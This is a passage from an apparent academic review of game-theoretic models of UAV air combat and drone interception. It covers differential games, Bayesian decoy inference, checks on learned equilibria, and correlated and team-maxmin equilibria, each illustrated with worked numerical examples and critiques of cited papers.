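A model can cover several rounds without being solved backwards from the last one. *Research on UAV Dynamic Adversarial Game Strategies* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each side two UAVs with two missiles apiece, and lets each UAV fire one missile in each of two rounds. A side can assign its targets in four ways each round, so it has 16 plans for the whole fight. The researchers put both sides' plans in one 16-by-16 matrix and solve it once. Each side therefore commits to its second-round targets before it knows the result of the first round, which makes this a single-move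 game with longer plans.

A small example shows how much a side can lose by fixing its plan in advance. Blue fires one missile in each of two rounds, with a hit probability of 0.5, at target A, worth 3 points, or target B, worth 1. Firing at A twice earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 points on average, and firing at A and then B earns 2. If Blue can see the result of its first shot at A, it fires at B if A was destroyed and at A again if not, which earns 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2.5. Cheng and colleagues update the chances of survival from one round to the next, but neither side in their game can change its plan in response.

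### Continuous motion: two attackers and two interceptors

The two-adversary game mentioned earlier, in which interceptors defend an asset, treats aircraft movement as continuous rather than divided into rounds. *A Differential Game Approach for Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (2020), by Garcia, Casbeer and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force Institute of Technology, models two Blue UAVs attacking a fixed asset defended by two Red interceptors. The Blue leader attacks, while its wingman flies in formation and then covers the leader's escape.

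The state in the attack stage consists of six numbers, the map coordinates of the leader and the two interceptors. Each aircraft controls only its heading. The stage ends when the leader comes within firing range of the asset, or when an interceptor blocks the leader by coming within firing range of it. If Red can force a block, the payoff is the leader's distance from the asset at that moment, which Blue tries to minimize and Red tries to maximize.

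Garcia and colleagues prove that under best play every aircraft flies in a straight line. The problem then comes down to geometry, namely which points the leader can reach before an interceptor gets within range. Take one interceptor that flies twice as fast as the leader, starts 20 units away and can fire from 2 units, all made-up numbers. If they fly straight at each other, the leader covers 6 units while the interceptor covers 12, and the remaining gap is 2. In general, a point is on the boundary of what the leader can reach if

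distance from the interceptor = ρ + β × distance from the leader,

where ρ is the firing range and β is the interceptor's speed divided by the leader's. In the example, 14 = 2 + 2 × 6. All the points that satisfy the equation form a curve called a Cartesian oval.

With two interceptors there are two ovals, and the leader can reach only the area inside both. It heads for the point in that area closest to the asset. Sometimes this point lies where the two ovals cross, and both interceptors then come within range at the same instant. In one arrangement the researchers draw, the leader could reach the asset against only one interceptor, but the two together can block it.

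The solution is a rule that turns the current positions into headings, and each aircraft reapplies it at every moment. This makes it more useful than a route computed in advance. If Red departs from its best strategy, the leader's rule works from the new positions and gets the leader closer to the asset than Red's best strategy would have allowed. Each interceptor can calculate both headings from the same six numbers, so the interceptors need to agree on where every aircraft is more than they need to exchange plans.

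That common picture, in which everyone knows every position exactly, is one of the model's simplifications. The aircraft also fly on a flat plane at constant speeds and turn instantly, and an interceptor within range always blocks the leader. The model uses a fixed firing range instead of the changing region from which a missile could actually reach its target. Garcia and colleagues defend the simple motion model by arguing that limits on turning matter less at long range than in a close fight.

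They tested this by applying the same rules to aircraft that take time to turn. In their example the leader ended up 13.91 units from the asset instead of the theoretical 13.99, about 0.6% less, because the interceptors started out pointing the wrong way and lost a little time turning. The simplification did worse in the retreat, which happens at closer range and also requires the leader to speed up. The payoff in the retreat is a weighted average of how far from the leader its wingman's missiles stop the two missiles chasing it. It fell from 3.24 to 2.93, or nearly 10%.

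These comparisons cover one starting arrangement, with both sides following rules derived from the simple model. An opponent that planned around the other side's slow turns might do better, and then the rules would no longer be an equilibrium. Garcia and colleagues note that adding heading and speed to the state makes the analysis significantly more complicated, and that the analysis then usually yields only routes computed in advance, which are of little use against an opponent who reacts.

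The model also does not work backwards from the retreat to the attack. In the two-missile example, the value of the second round affects the choice in the first. Here the attack stage has its own payoff, the distance to the asset, and the retreat begins wherever the attack ends. If the attack payoff included survival, the leader might turn back a little sooner to get a better start on its escape. The retreat analysis covers only situations in which the defending missiles can succeed, and it leaves the others to later work.

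### Payoffs known only as ranges

All the models so far in this section need exact probabilities and scores. Some researchers replace uncertain numbers with ranges. *Game decision making of UAV aerial combat based on robust optimization* lets each side's chance of destroying a target vary within limits, and uses both the expected result and its variance to look for an equilibrium. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-UAV counter-game model based on uncertain information*, apply a decision method for interval values. According to Cheng and colleagues, Liu, Wu, Wang and Zhou (2022) combined interval payoffs with a particle swarm search for mixed equilibria. The 2023 cluster model from the previous section also lets scores vary within ranges.

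In the high/low game, suppose Blue knows only that an undefended low attack succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Blue can solve the game with the lowest, middle or highest value in that range, and the answer depends on which it uses.

| Value Blue uses | Probability of attacking high | Guaranteed payoff if the truth is 0.4 | Guaranteed payoff if the truth is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
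| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The cautious choice has the best worst case, but only by 0.02 over the middle choice, and it gives up 0.05 if the true values are favourable. Which row Blue should prefer depends on how likely the different values are, which a range does not show. Overlapping ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5, also have no natural order, so an interval method needs a rule for ranking them, and that rule reflects someone's attitude to risk.

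A range also stays fixed for the whole fight, so Blue never narrows it in response to what Red does. That is acceptable for a missile's hit probability, since Blue may learn little about it from Red's behaviour, but not for Red's intentions.

### Working out what the enemy wants

Suppose a Red formation flies straight at Blue. It may be a real attack or a decoy meant to draw Blue's aircraft away from something else. Real attackers make up 20% of Red formations and always come straight in, while decoys can come straight in or stay back. Blue can send its aircraft out or keep them back. Blue loses 3 if it keeps them back against a real attack and 1 if it sends them out against a decoy. A decoy that comes in gains 1 if Blue sends its aircraft out and loses 1 if Blue keeps them back. A decoy that stays back gets 0.

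When Blue sees a direct approach, its estimate of the chance of a real attack should depend on how often decoys also approach directly. If records show that 25% of decoys come straight in, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a real attack is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. Blue should send its aircraft out, since its average loss is 0.5 if it sends them and 1.5 if it keeps them back. But if Blue always does this, the enemy should send every decoy straight in. The chance of a real attack after a direct approach is then only 0.2, while Blue still believes it is 0.5.

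In the stable solution, decoys approach directly 75% of the time. When Blue sees a direct approach, the probability that the aircraft is not a decoy is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.25, and both of Blue's options then have an expected loss of 0.75. Blue sends its aircraft out half the time, so decoys gain nothing on average whether they approach directly or not.

This is a perfect Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium consists of a strategy for every player and a belief at every point where a player must choose without knowing everything. Two conditions have to hold:

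- At each of those points, every player's strategy is the best one for the rest of the game, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies.
- The beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever the strategies give the observation a probability above zero.

"Perfect" means that a strategy must be best at every point, not just at the start, which rules out threats a player would not carry out. Once the decoys react, Blue's 50% belief fails the second condition because it is based on a strategy they no longer use.

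*Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (2026) builds a game with the same elements. One UAV interferes with another's radio link and may be a harmless neighbour or a jammer. The defender sees only its own signal quality, estimates the probability that the other UAV is a jammer, and chooses a response. Zha, Chen and Peng's *Dynamic multi-team antagonistic games model with incomplete information* (2015) set out a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium for games among several teams and applied it to UAVs.

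### Ren's model

Ren and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an combine inference about intentions with learning. They first score the overall situation of the cooperating UAVs. Then, within an incomplete-information game, they use a dynamic Bayesian network to infer the opponent's tactical intention.

A dynamic Bayesian network links variables by probabilities and repeats them at each time step. The enemy's intention is a hidden variable that may change over time, and the enemy's visible behaviour gives evidence about it. In a made-up example, Blue starts with a 0.2 belief that Red is attacking. At each step, an attacker keeps attacking with probability 0.9, and a non-attacker starts attacking with probability 0.1. Before Blue sees anything new, its belief becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Red then turns towards Blue, which an attacker does with probability 0.8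 and a non-attacker with probability 0.2. Blue's belief rises to 0.208 ÷ (0.208 + 0.148), or about 0.58. If Red turns towards Blue again at the next step, the belief rises to about 0.84.

In the last part of the method, Ren and colleagues choose manoeuvres with multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, a learning algorithm in which each aircraft has one neural network that picks its actions and another that estimates how well those actions will turn out. During training, the second network also takes the other aircraft's actions as input. The researchers' stated aim is to find the game's perfect Bayes–Nash equilibrium. In simulations, they found effective synergies and cooperative tactics among the UAVs.

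Good teamwork is reasonable to look for, but it is not evidence of an equilibrium, because the four Blue aircraft could coordinate perfectly and still fall for the same decoy every time. The network's probabilities have the same problem as the 25% figure in the decoy example. They describe how an opponent with a given intention behaves, but an opponent that knows it is being watched has a reason to behave differently. The inference is part of an equilibrium only if its probabilities match what such an opponent would choose to do.

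Newer work on predicting intentions has the same difficulty. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* feeds a fixed number of the enemy's recent positions, velocities and headings into a neural network with a memory, on the premise that past movement reveals intent. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses short pieces of a flight path, because waiting for the whole path would take too long in combat. By its own account, it does not model deceptive or cooperative behaviour, both of which are common in real fights. A system that takes movement at face value would be fooled by a bluff like that of the Han horsemen, who advanced as though they had an army behind them.

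### Does a settled training curve show an equilibrium?

*MADRL-based UAV swarm non-cooperative game under incomplete information* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares several learning methods in simulated fights between swarms. One of them, multi-agent soft actor-critic, had much higher hit and win rates than the rest. Researchers usually plot a measure of progress during training, and the curve tends to flatten after enough practice. From one such curve, the loss of the networks that estimate future payoffs, the paper draws the strong conclusion that the game's Nash equilibrium can be reached.

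The loss measures prediction error, so it is small when a network correctly predicts the payoff from the aircraft's current strategies, even if those strategies are bad. Suppose Blue always attacks high in the high/low game and Red always defends high. A network that predicts 0.2 has no error, but Blue could get 0.6 by attacking low.

Training includes some random experimentation, so Blue would soon discover the low route in a game this small. In a long fight, an improvement may require two aircraft to change several manoeuvres at once, and random changes may never produce that combination. Even if training finds every improvement, it may not reach an equilibrium. Blue would switch to the low route, Red would follow, Blue would return to the high route and Red would follow again. If the program also makes smaller adjustments as training goes on, which is common, the curve could flatten while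 the two sides are still partway through this cycle.

There may be no equilibrium to find. *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* notes that stochastic games in general need not have one. Its theorem covers games with a finite number of players, states, actions and stages. Wang and colleagues' simulator has a continuous observation space, so the theorem does not settle whether an equilibrium exists there.

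Testing a solution against alternative strategies gives better evidence that it is an equilibrium than a loss curve does, but the choice of alternatives matters. Cheng and colleagues tested their solution to a 16-by-16 game by generating 200 random mixed strategies for each side. None did better than the reported equilibrium, in which Red always uses its 6th plan and Blue uses its 11th plan about 96% of the time and its 12th plan the rest. Red's payoff at that equilibrium was 2.9709.

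The published matrix shows that this is not quite an equilibrium. Against Red's 6th plan, Blue's 11th gives Red 2.9607 and its 12th gives Red 3.2024, so Blue does better by dropping the 12th. Red's 6th plan is also its best reply to Blue's 11th, so the pair is an equilibrium without any mixing. None of the random strategies matched this equilibrium because each spread some probability over many bad plans. When the researchers checked single plans separately, they found that the 6th and 11th were best replies to each other, but they treated the pair as an approximation of the mixed solution.

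The error is only about 0.3%, and a linear program would have found the exact answer. A learned policy for a whole fight has no printed matrix to check. The proper test is to measure its exploitability by holding one side's strategy fixed, training an opponent specifically to beat it, and measuring how much the opponent gains. For a method like Ren's, that opponent must also be free to fake its intentions, or the test won't cover the inference network's assumptions.

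## Correlated equilibrium: coordinating through a shared signal

Matrix games treat each team as one player, which assumes that all its aircraft act on the same random draw. Correlated equilibrium models that draw explicitly. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea for players who choose separately and may have different goals. The draw determines a recommendation for each player, and the arrangement is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by deviating from their own recommendation.

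### A coin that assigns the targets

Two interceptors each choose target A, worth 3, or target B, worth 2 (the numbers are made up). Each earns the value of its target if they choose different targets, and nothing if they choose the same one.

Suppose the interceptors have no contact and each chooses A with probability *p*. Each then earns 3(1 − *p*) on average by choosing A and 2*p* by choosing B. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 3/5, which gives the mixed Nash equilibrium. There, each interceptor averages 1.2, and they choose the same target 52% of the time.

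Now let both see the same fair coin. On heads the first takes A and the second takes B, and on tails they swap.

| Choices (first, second) | Payoffs | Probability with separate choices | Probability with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A, B | 3, 2 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B, A | 2, 3 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Each interceptor now earns 2.5 on average. The one that gets B would rather have A, but its partner is already going there, so switching would earn it 0 instead of 2.

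Like the coin, the fixed rule "the first interceptor always takes A" avoids duplication and is a Nash equilibrium. If both aircraft wanted only the highest total, it would work as well as the coin. The coin is better when the two have separate interests, because it treats them equally. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, makes the same point with a very similar game, the "battle of the sexes".

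### When obeying pays

In general, a device draws a joint action, which is a list with one action for each player, from a probability distribution *p* that everyone knows. It then gives each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every action *a<sub>i</sub>* that the device might recommend and every alternative *b<sub>i</sub>*,

Σ<sub>*a*<sub>−*i*</sub></sub> *p*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a*<sub>−*i*</sub>) [*u<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a*<sub>−*i*</sub>) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *a*<sub>−*i*</sub>)] ≥ 0.

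Here *a*<sub>−*i*</sub> is everyone else's actions and *u<sub>i</sub>* is player *i*'s payoff. The sum compares obeying with switching, using what the player can infer about the others from its own recommendation. For an interceptor that is recommended B, the sum is 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1.

A signal can fail this test even when everyone would be better off following it. Suppose two interceptors attacking A together earn 2.2 each. Each would still earn an average of 2.5 by following the coin, but an interceptor told to attack B could now switch to A and earn 2.2 instead of 2. The sum becomes 0.5 × (2 − 2.2) = −0.1, so the coin fails the test. Both interceptors end up attacking A and earning 2.2.

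The test is meant for players who decide for themselves. If one air force owns both aircraft and gives them the same payoff, neither can gain from abandoning the best joint plan. The test matters more when the aircraft belong to allies with different priorities or when one player is a human pilot. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies: Back to the roots*, report that a vast majority of human subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

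Software can also be committed to following a recommendation before it receives one. Forges and Ray reproduce a game from 1978 whose only correlated equilibrium pays each of two players 3. If both commit in advance to following a certain device's recommendations, they earn 4 each on average, and neither would do better by staying out. This arrangement, called a coarse correlated equilibrium, depends on the commitment because a player with the worst recommendation gets 2 and could get 4 by switching.

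### Finding the best signal

Aumann notes that correlated equilibria are simpler to compute than Nash equilibria. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and the conditions on them are all linear. If *p*<sub>AB</sub> is the probability that the first interceptor takes A and the second takes B, the original game has four conditions:

- 3*p*<sub>AB</sub> ≥ 2*p*<sub>AA</sub> and 2*p*<sub>BA</sub> ≥ 3*p*<sub>BB</sub> for the first interceptor,
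- 3*p*<sub>BA</sub> ≥ 2*p*<sub>AA</sub> and 2*p*<sub>AB</sub> ≥ 3*p*<sub>BB</sub> for the second.

Any four probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy these conditions form a correlated equilibrium. The separate choices in the table satisfy all four conditions with equality (3 × 0.24 = 2 × 0.36, for example). A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent, as Fernando, Senanayake and Swany (2021) note in *CoCo Games*, their paper on drone swarms.

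Choosing the best signal is then a linear program. Maximising the total payoff, 5(*p*<sub>AB</sub> + *p*<sub>BA</sub>), rules out duplication but leaves open how often each interceptor gets A. Maximising the payoff of the worse-off interceptor gives the fair coin. Somebody has to choose between these goals, as with the weights in the matrix games.

### Signals that work because players know less

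Both interceptors can see the result of the coin toss, but some other devices work only if neither player knows the other's instructions. Aumann's example is the game of "chicken", represented here by two aircraft approaching the same narrow gap. Each can press on or yield. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one presses on, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both press on, each gets 0.

The three Nash equilibria give the two aircraft expected payoffs of (7, 2), (2, 7) and about (4.67, 4.67). Aumann's device chooses with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first presses on" and "only the second presses on". Each aircraft's payoff then averages 5, and no random choice among the Nash equilibria can give both aircraft that much.

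An aircraft told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or press on. Yielding earns it an average of (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 and pressing on earns (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5, so it yields. If it knew that the other would also yield, it would press on and earn 7. A radio link that let the two compare instructions would therefore break the equilibrium. In a slightly larger game from Aumann's 1974 paper, which Forges and Ray retell, the device draws A, B or C. The first player learns only whether it drew A, and the second only whether it drew C.

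Linear programming finds an even better signal for the narrow gap. Both aircraft yield half the time, and each presses on alone a quarter of the time, giving each an expected payoff of 5.25. But an aircraft told to yield then has the same expected payoff whether it yields or presses on. If pressing on alone were actually worth 7.1, it would disobey. Aumann's device would still work despite that error, because it leaves a margin of 0.5 in favor of yielding.

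Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, let the designer choose this margin. They treat the players' costs as uncertain and require each condition to hold with a chosen probability. In their experiments, this reduced the cost of the actual outcomes by up to 35% at intermediate confidence levels. Requiring more confidence did not always improve the results, because it leaves fewer signals to choose from.

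### Two drones against one defender

Teammates with a common payoff have no reason to disobey a shared signal, but they may need one to stay together without being predictable. Suppose two drones can each go left or right, and a defender guards one side. The drones win 1 if both go to the unguarded side and 0 otherwise. Apart from the labels, this is the game from Celli and Gatti in which two teammates win only if both match the opponent's choice.

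If the drones choose independently, going left with probabilities *x* and *y*, they win with probability *xy* when the defender guards the right and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) when it guards the left. The product of these two probabilities is *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4. If each drone tosses a fair coin, they win with probability 1/4 whichever side the defender guards.

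With a secret shared coin, they win half the time whichever side the defender guards. They can't guarantee more, because the defender can also choose its side by tossing a coin.

Without a shared signal, the solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept from *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). The teammates randomize independently, using mixed strategies that maximize the team's guaranteed payoff. For the drones, that payoff is the maximum over *x* and *y* of the smaller of *xy* and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

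Some Nash equilibria are much worse for a team than others. Suppose both drones always go left and the defender always guards the left. The drones win nothing, yet neither can gain by changing alone, since a single drone on the right also wins nothing. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium, and its value is unique. A designer who aims for it therefore doesn't have to choose among equilibria that differ in value to the team.

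This solution still depends on which side chooses first. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, looks at the game from the defender's side. If the defender must choose its probabilities first and the drones know them, both drones can go to the less guarded side and win at least half the time. If the drones must choose first, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game. Farina suggests using the word "equilibrium" carefully for a solution that lacks this property.

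A coordination device removes the gap. Celli and Gatti define a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device, which draws a joint plan for the team before play begins. In Farina's description, the teammates meet in secret, write several complete plans and put each in its own envelope. Just before the game, they draw one envelope at random, with probabilities chosen to maximise the payoff they can guarantee, and follow its plan without talking.

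*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) studies how much a team can lose without such a device. Celli and Gatti give the bound for games with a single move. With *n* players including the enemy, *m* actions each, and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the device multiplies the team's payoff by at most *m*<sup>*n*−2</sup>. For the two drones that is a factor of 2. If four drones all had to choose the one route out of three that the defender had left open, the factor would be 27, because they would succeed one time in 81 with separate choices and one time in three with a shared draw.

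### When the signal fails or leaks

The drones need some physical way to share the coin. Suppose the first drone tosses it and radios the result, and the link loses the message with a known probability *d*. The first drone can't tell whether the message arrived, and the defender can't tell either. When the second drone hears nothing, it tosses its own coin. The drones then win with probability

(1 − *d*) × 1/2 + *d* × 1/4 = 1/2 − *d*/4.

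With a loss rate of 20%, they win 45% of the time. The multiplication argument from the independent case applies here too and shows that no other way of using this link guarantees a higher win rate.

The drones can do better if both know when the link is down and they agree always to go left in that case. With *d* = 0.2, they can compensate by going left only 3/8 of the time when the link works. Overall they go left with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.5, so the defender gains nothing by favoring one side. A default side keeps their chance of winning at the full 1/2 as long as the link fails no more than half the time. But a defender that is jamming the link may know when it is down, and would then guard the left. The drones would have to go back to separate coins during each failure, and their chance of winning would return to 1/2 − *d*/4.

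Farina points out that teammates can also agree on a random plan without communicating if they share a signal such as a clock. The drones feed the time into identical random number generators and get the same draw. This makes jamming the link useless in the two-drone game, but it doesn't help a shooter that needs to know what a teammate has just seen.

The defender also gains by stealing the generator's settings. If it can predict the coin, it guards the correct side every time, and drones that still follow the coin never win. Once the leak is known, the drones can toss separate coins and win with probability 1/4 again. If a leak is only suspected, with estimated probability *e*, following the shared coin wins with probability (1 − *e*)/2, which is better than 1/4 as long as *e* is below 1/2.

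Teams that learn by trial and error face the same limit of 1/4 if each member ends up with a separate random policy. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) adds a shared signal, which a program draws at the start of each game and feeds to each teammate's neural network. The signal means nothing at first, and the networks learn to attach a plan to it. In tests on coordination games, this method reached the coordinated solution where earlier learning algorithms had not. The researchers also tested it on a patrolling game on a grid, which is far simpler than an air battle.

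### What a signal cannot add

In a two-player zero-sum game, a shared signal adds nothing to either side's value. The high/low game is worth 0.44 to Blue. If a device that made recommendations to both sides gave Blue more than 0.44 on average, Red would ignore it and defend high 60% of the time, which holds Blue to 0.44. If the device gave Blue less than 0.44, Blue would ignore it and play its own optimal mix, which guarantees 0.44.

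The coin helps the two drones because they are separate players in a three-player game with the defender. It lets them do what one operator controlling both drones could do, and 1/2 is the value of the two-player game between that operator and the defender. A matrix whose rows are plans for a whole formation therefore already includes a perfect shared signal. Switching such a model from Nash to correlated equilibrium would not raise Blue's payoff, so it would be more useful to ask whether the formation can share the random draw.

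Red may also be a team with a signal of its own. Carminati and colleagues handle this by replacing each team with a coordinator and looking for a Nash equilibrium between the two coordinators. Each signal stays inside its own team. Two hostile aircraft that both want to avoid a mid-air collision are not playing a zero-sum game, so in principle a common signal could help them, as it does at the narrow gap, if both trusted whoever sent it.

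The zero-sum result also requires the two sides to agree on the probabilities. Aumann's 1987 paper shows that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without any coin if each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, this is common knowledge, and all of them start from the same probabilities. The paper then drops the last assumption. In one zero-sum game, the first player wins 1 from the second if both play well. If they hold different beliefs about the same random events, both can expect to win 3, and each acts sensibly on its own beliefs even though the two expectations can't both be right.

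### Many players

The linear program for the two interceptors has four unknowns. A program for *n* players with *m* actions each has one unknown for every joint action, or *m<sup>n</sup>* in all. Ten aircraft with four options each have 1,048,576 joint actions, but only 120 conditions are needed to ensure that no aircraft can gain by disobeying its signal. Designers who apply correlated equilibrium to warships or drone interceptors face the same growth in the number of unknowns.

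Im, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria*, avoid listing the joint actions by computing several Nash equilibria and then looking for the best weighted average of them. Each Nash equilibrium takes only *m* × *n* numbers to store, which are the probabilities each player assigns to its own actions. Any weighted average of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, because each one satisfies the linear conditions and averaging preserves them. For the two interceptors, averaging "first takes A" and "second takes A" with equal weights gives the fair coin.

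The researchers tested the method on two to seven queues of aircraft competing for one to three runways. The method's average delay cost was up to 50.4% lower than that of a single Nash equilibrium. At worst, it was 0.066% above that of the exact correlated equilibrium.

That figure covers only the cases the exact method could solve, which had at most 512 joint actions. Five aircraft with four options each already have 1,024. The reduced-rank method handled cases with up to about two million, but the researchers had no exact answers to compare it with in the larger cases. They expect the approximation to get worse as games grow, since the method finds a smaller share of the Nash equilibria. The exact method's low limit probably comes from their choice of solver, because ordinary linear-programming software handles far more than 512 unknowns.

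The runway problem also suits the method because the best outcome on one runway, where a single queue uses it while the others wait, is already a Nash equilibrium. At the narrow gap, the best outcome is for both aircraft to yield, which is not a Nash equilibrium. The best average of Nash equilibria there gives each aircraft a payoff of about 4.67, 11% less than the 5.25 from the best correlated equilibrium. In a team fight, the difference would depend on whether the best joint plans are Nash equilibria.

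Fernando and colleagues reduce the size of the problem differently, for drones that provide wireless coverage. Each drone's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in the network. If each of ten aircraft had four options and two neighbours, its payoff table would have 64 entries instead of more than a million. This works when distant aircraft don't affect each other, which is harder to assume when any of them might fire at the same target.

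Teams with a shared payoff and several moves have a similar problem, since the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Celli and Gatti proved that the device can draw from only a few of them, because there is always an equilibrium in which the number of plans used grows no faster than the game. Their algorithm starts with a small set of plans and adds useful ones, much like the double oracle, but finding the next plan to add is a hard problem, even to solve approximately.

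## Correlated equilibrium in defence: warships, radars, pursuit and drone interceptors

Models of air combat rarely use correlated equilibrium, and no published model of a fight between two teams of combat aircraft appears to use it by name. Most use Nash equilibrium. For example, *UAV Air Combat Game Based on Iteration Method* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) finds a mixed Nash equilibrium for a payoff matrix. Others train policies by reinforcement learning, which Pierron and Lahire survey. Ren and colleagues combine learning with a search for an equilibrium.

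The theory suggests this is because a signal sent to both enemies adds nothing to a two-player zero-sum game, and aircraft with one owner and one payoff have no motive to disobey instructions. Correlated equilibrium is more useful when players on the same side have their own priorities, or when no central controller can reach them. In aviation, such uses have mostly been civil. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (2026) applies the idea to the landing order of competing airlines' aircraft, and *Cooperative and Distributed Reinforcement Learning of Drones for Field Coverage* (2018) applies it to drones that must agree on how to cover a field. The nearest military case in the air is drones intercepting other drones.

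### Interceptors without a radio link

In *Task allocation without direct communication*, Yang, Bai and Quan (2026) consider a team of interceptors that faces a hostile swarm and cannot communicate by radio. The researchers, from Beihang University and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, argue that physically capturing or jamming drones does not work against a coordinated swarm. Existing methods for dividing targets among robots depend heavily on communication.

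*CARE* (2026), a paper on perimeter defence, describes the standard method for dividing targets among defenders, which is an auction. Each defender lists targets and bids on them, and the defenders exchange bids until no two are bidding on the same target. This requires a working communications link during an attack, when the enemy has most reason to jam it.

Yang and colleagues replace the exchange of bids with what they call active observation, and each interceptor then chooses its own target. They model the choice as a graphical game, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of its neighbours. Suppose ten interceptors fly in a line towards eleven attackers, and each can reach only the attackers ahead to its left and right. Only adjacent interceptors can then choose the same target.

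However, neighbours change as aircraft move. Fernando and colleagues, whose model of drone coverage is also a graphical game, criticise earlier graphical models of mobile sensors for assuming fixed neighbourhoods and ignoring how the robots move.

### The Hungarian algorithm as a benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared their method with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to pair workers with jobs for the highest total score. The algorithm needs all the scores in one place. Here are made-up scores for three interceptors and three attackers.

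| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interceptor 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Interceptor 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

All three interceptors score highest against A, and if each went for its best target, none would stop B or C. A nearest-target rule can fail in the same way. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) uses such a rule as a baseline, along with one that weighs ease of interception against duplication. The Hungarian algorithm sends interceptor 1 to B, 2 to A and 3 to C, for a total score of 1.9. If interceptor 1 took A instead, the total would be at most 1.6.

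For any table of scores, the pairing with the highest total is also an equilibrium, provided that an interceptor scores nothing against an attacker a teammate has taken. If one interceptor could do better by moving to a free attacker, the total would go up, so the pairing would not have been the best. Since no joint choice can beat this total, the best correlated equilibrium has the same total as the pairing the Hungarian algorithm finds.

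Yang and colleagues tested their method in real flights and in software-in-the-loop simulations, which run the aircraft's actual control software in a simulated world. They report that it covered the targets about as well as centralised methods like the Hungarian algorithm and earned a comparable total payoff. With payoffs like those in the table, theory predicts a comparable total when all the interceptors see the same thing, so the flights are the more interesting evidence because they test whether the interceptors can see well enough.

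The benchmark, the Hungarian algorithm, treats attackers as tasks to be assigned, so matching its results is little evidence that a method would work against a swarm that changes course when it sees which interceptor is pursuing which drone.

Centralised benchmarks can also lose for reasons unrelated to who assigns the targets. In *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (2026), defenders using the Hungarian algorithm waited at the boundary until they detected a target, and never got close enough for a capture. The distributed method moved its defenders forward in advance. The paper attributes the difference to this early move, which a central controller could also have made.

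### Where the signal comes from when nobody talks

Interceptors without a radio link have no device to tell them their parts, so they have to get the same effect some other way.

Sometimes the interceptors need no draw. If all three in the example have the same table and the same rule for choosing a pairing, each can work out the whole plan and carry out its own part. They also need a tie-breaking rule fixed before take-off, such as preferring the lower serial number. This method can fail if their tables differ. Suppose interceptor 1 has a poor view of interceptor 2 and scores it at 0.4 against A instead of 0.8. Interceptor 1 then calculates that it should take A. Interceptor 2, with the correct figures, also goes to A, and no interceptor goes to B.

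Interceptors that watch each other can correct such mistakes, and can even do without a shared coin. Suppose two interceptors each toss their own coin to choose between two attackers, turn towards their choices, and look at each other. If both have turned the same way, they toss again. The chance that they still have the same target is 1/2 after the first toss, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third. Once they choose different targets, each is equally likely to have either one, as with a shared fair coin.

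This takes time, especially in a long line. Suppose there are ten interceptors and another weapon has already stopped the leftmost attacker. The first interceptor must now take the second attacker, the second interceptor must take the third, and so on down the line. If each interceptor can detect the change only by seeing its neighbour turn, nine interceptors must turn one after another before the tenth can choose its target.

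The enemy can watch the turns too. This does no harm when the attackers are on a fixed course, but it would defeat the plan of the two drones in the previous section, because the defender would go to the side they had picked. The method also relies on both interceptors tossing again fairly. If A is worth more than B, an interceptor that always flies towards A and never gives way will get it every time. One owner can program all its interceptors to toss fairly, but allies would have to trust each other's software.

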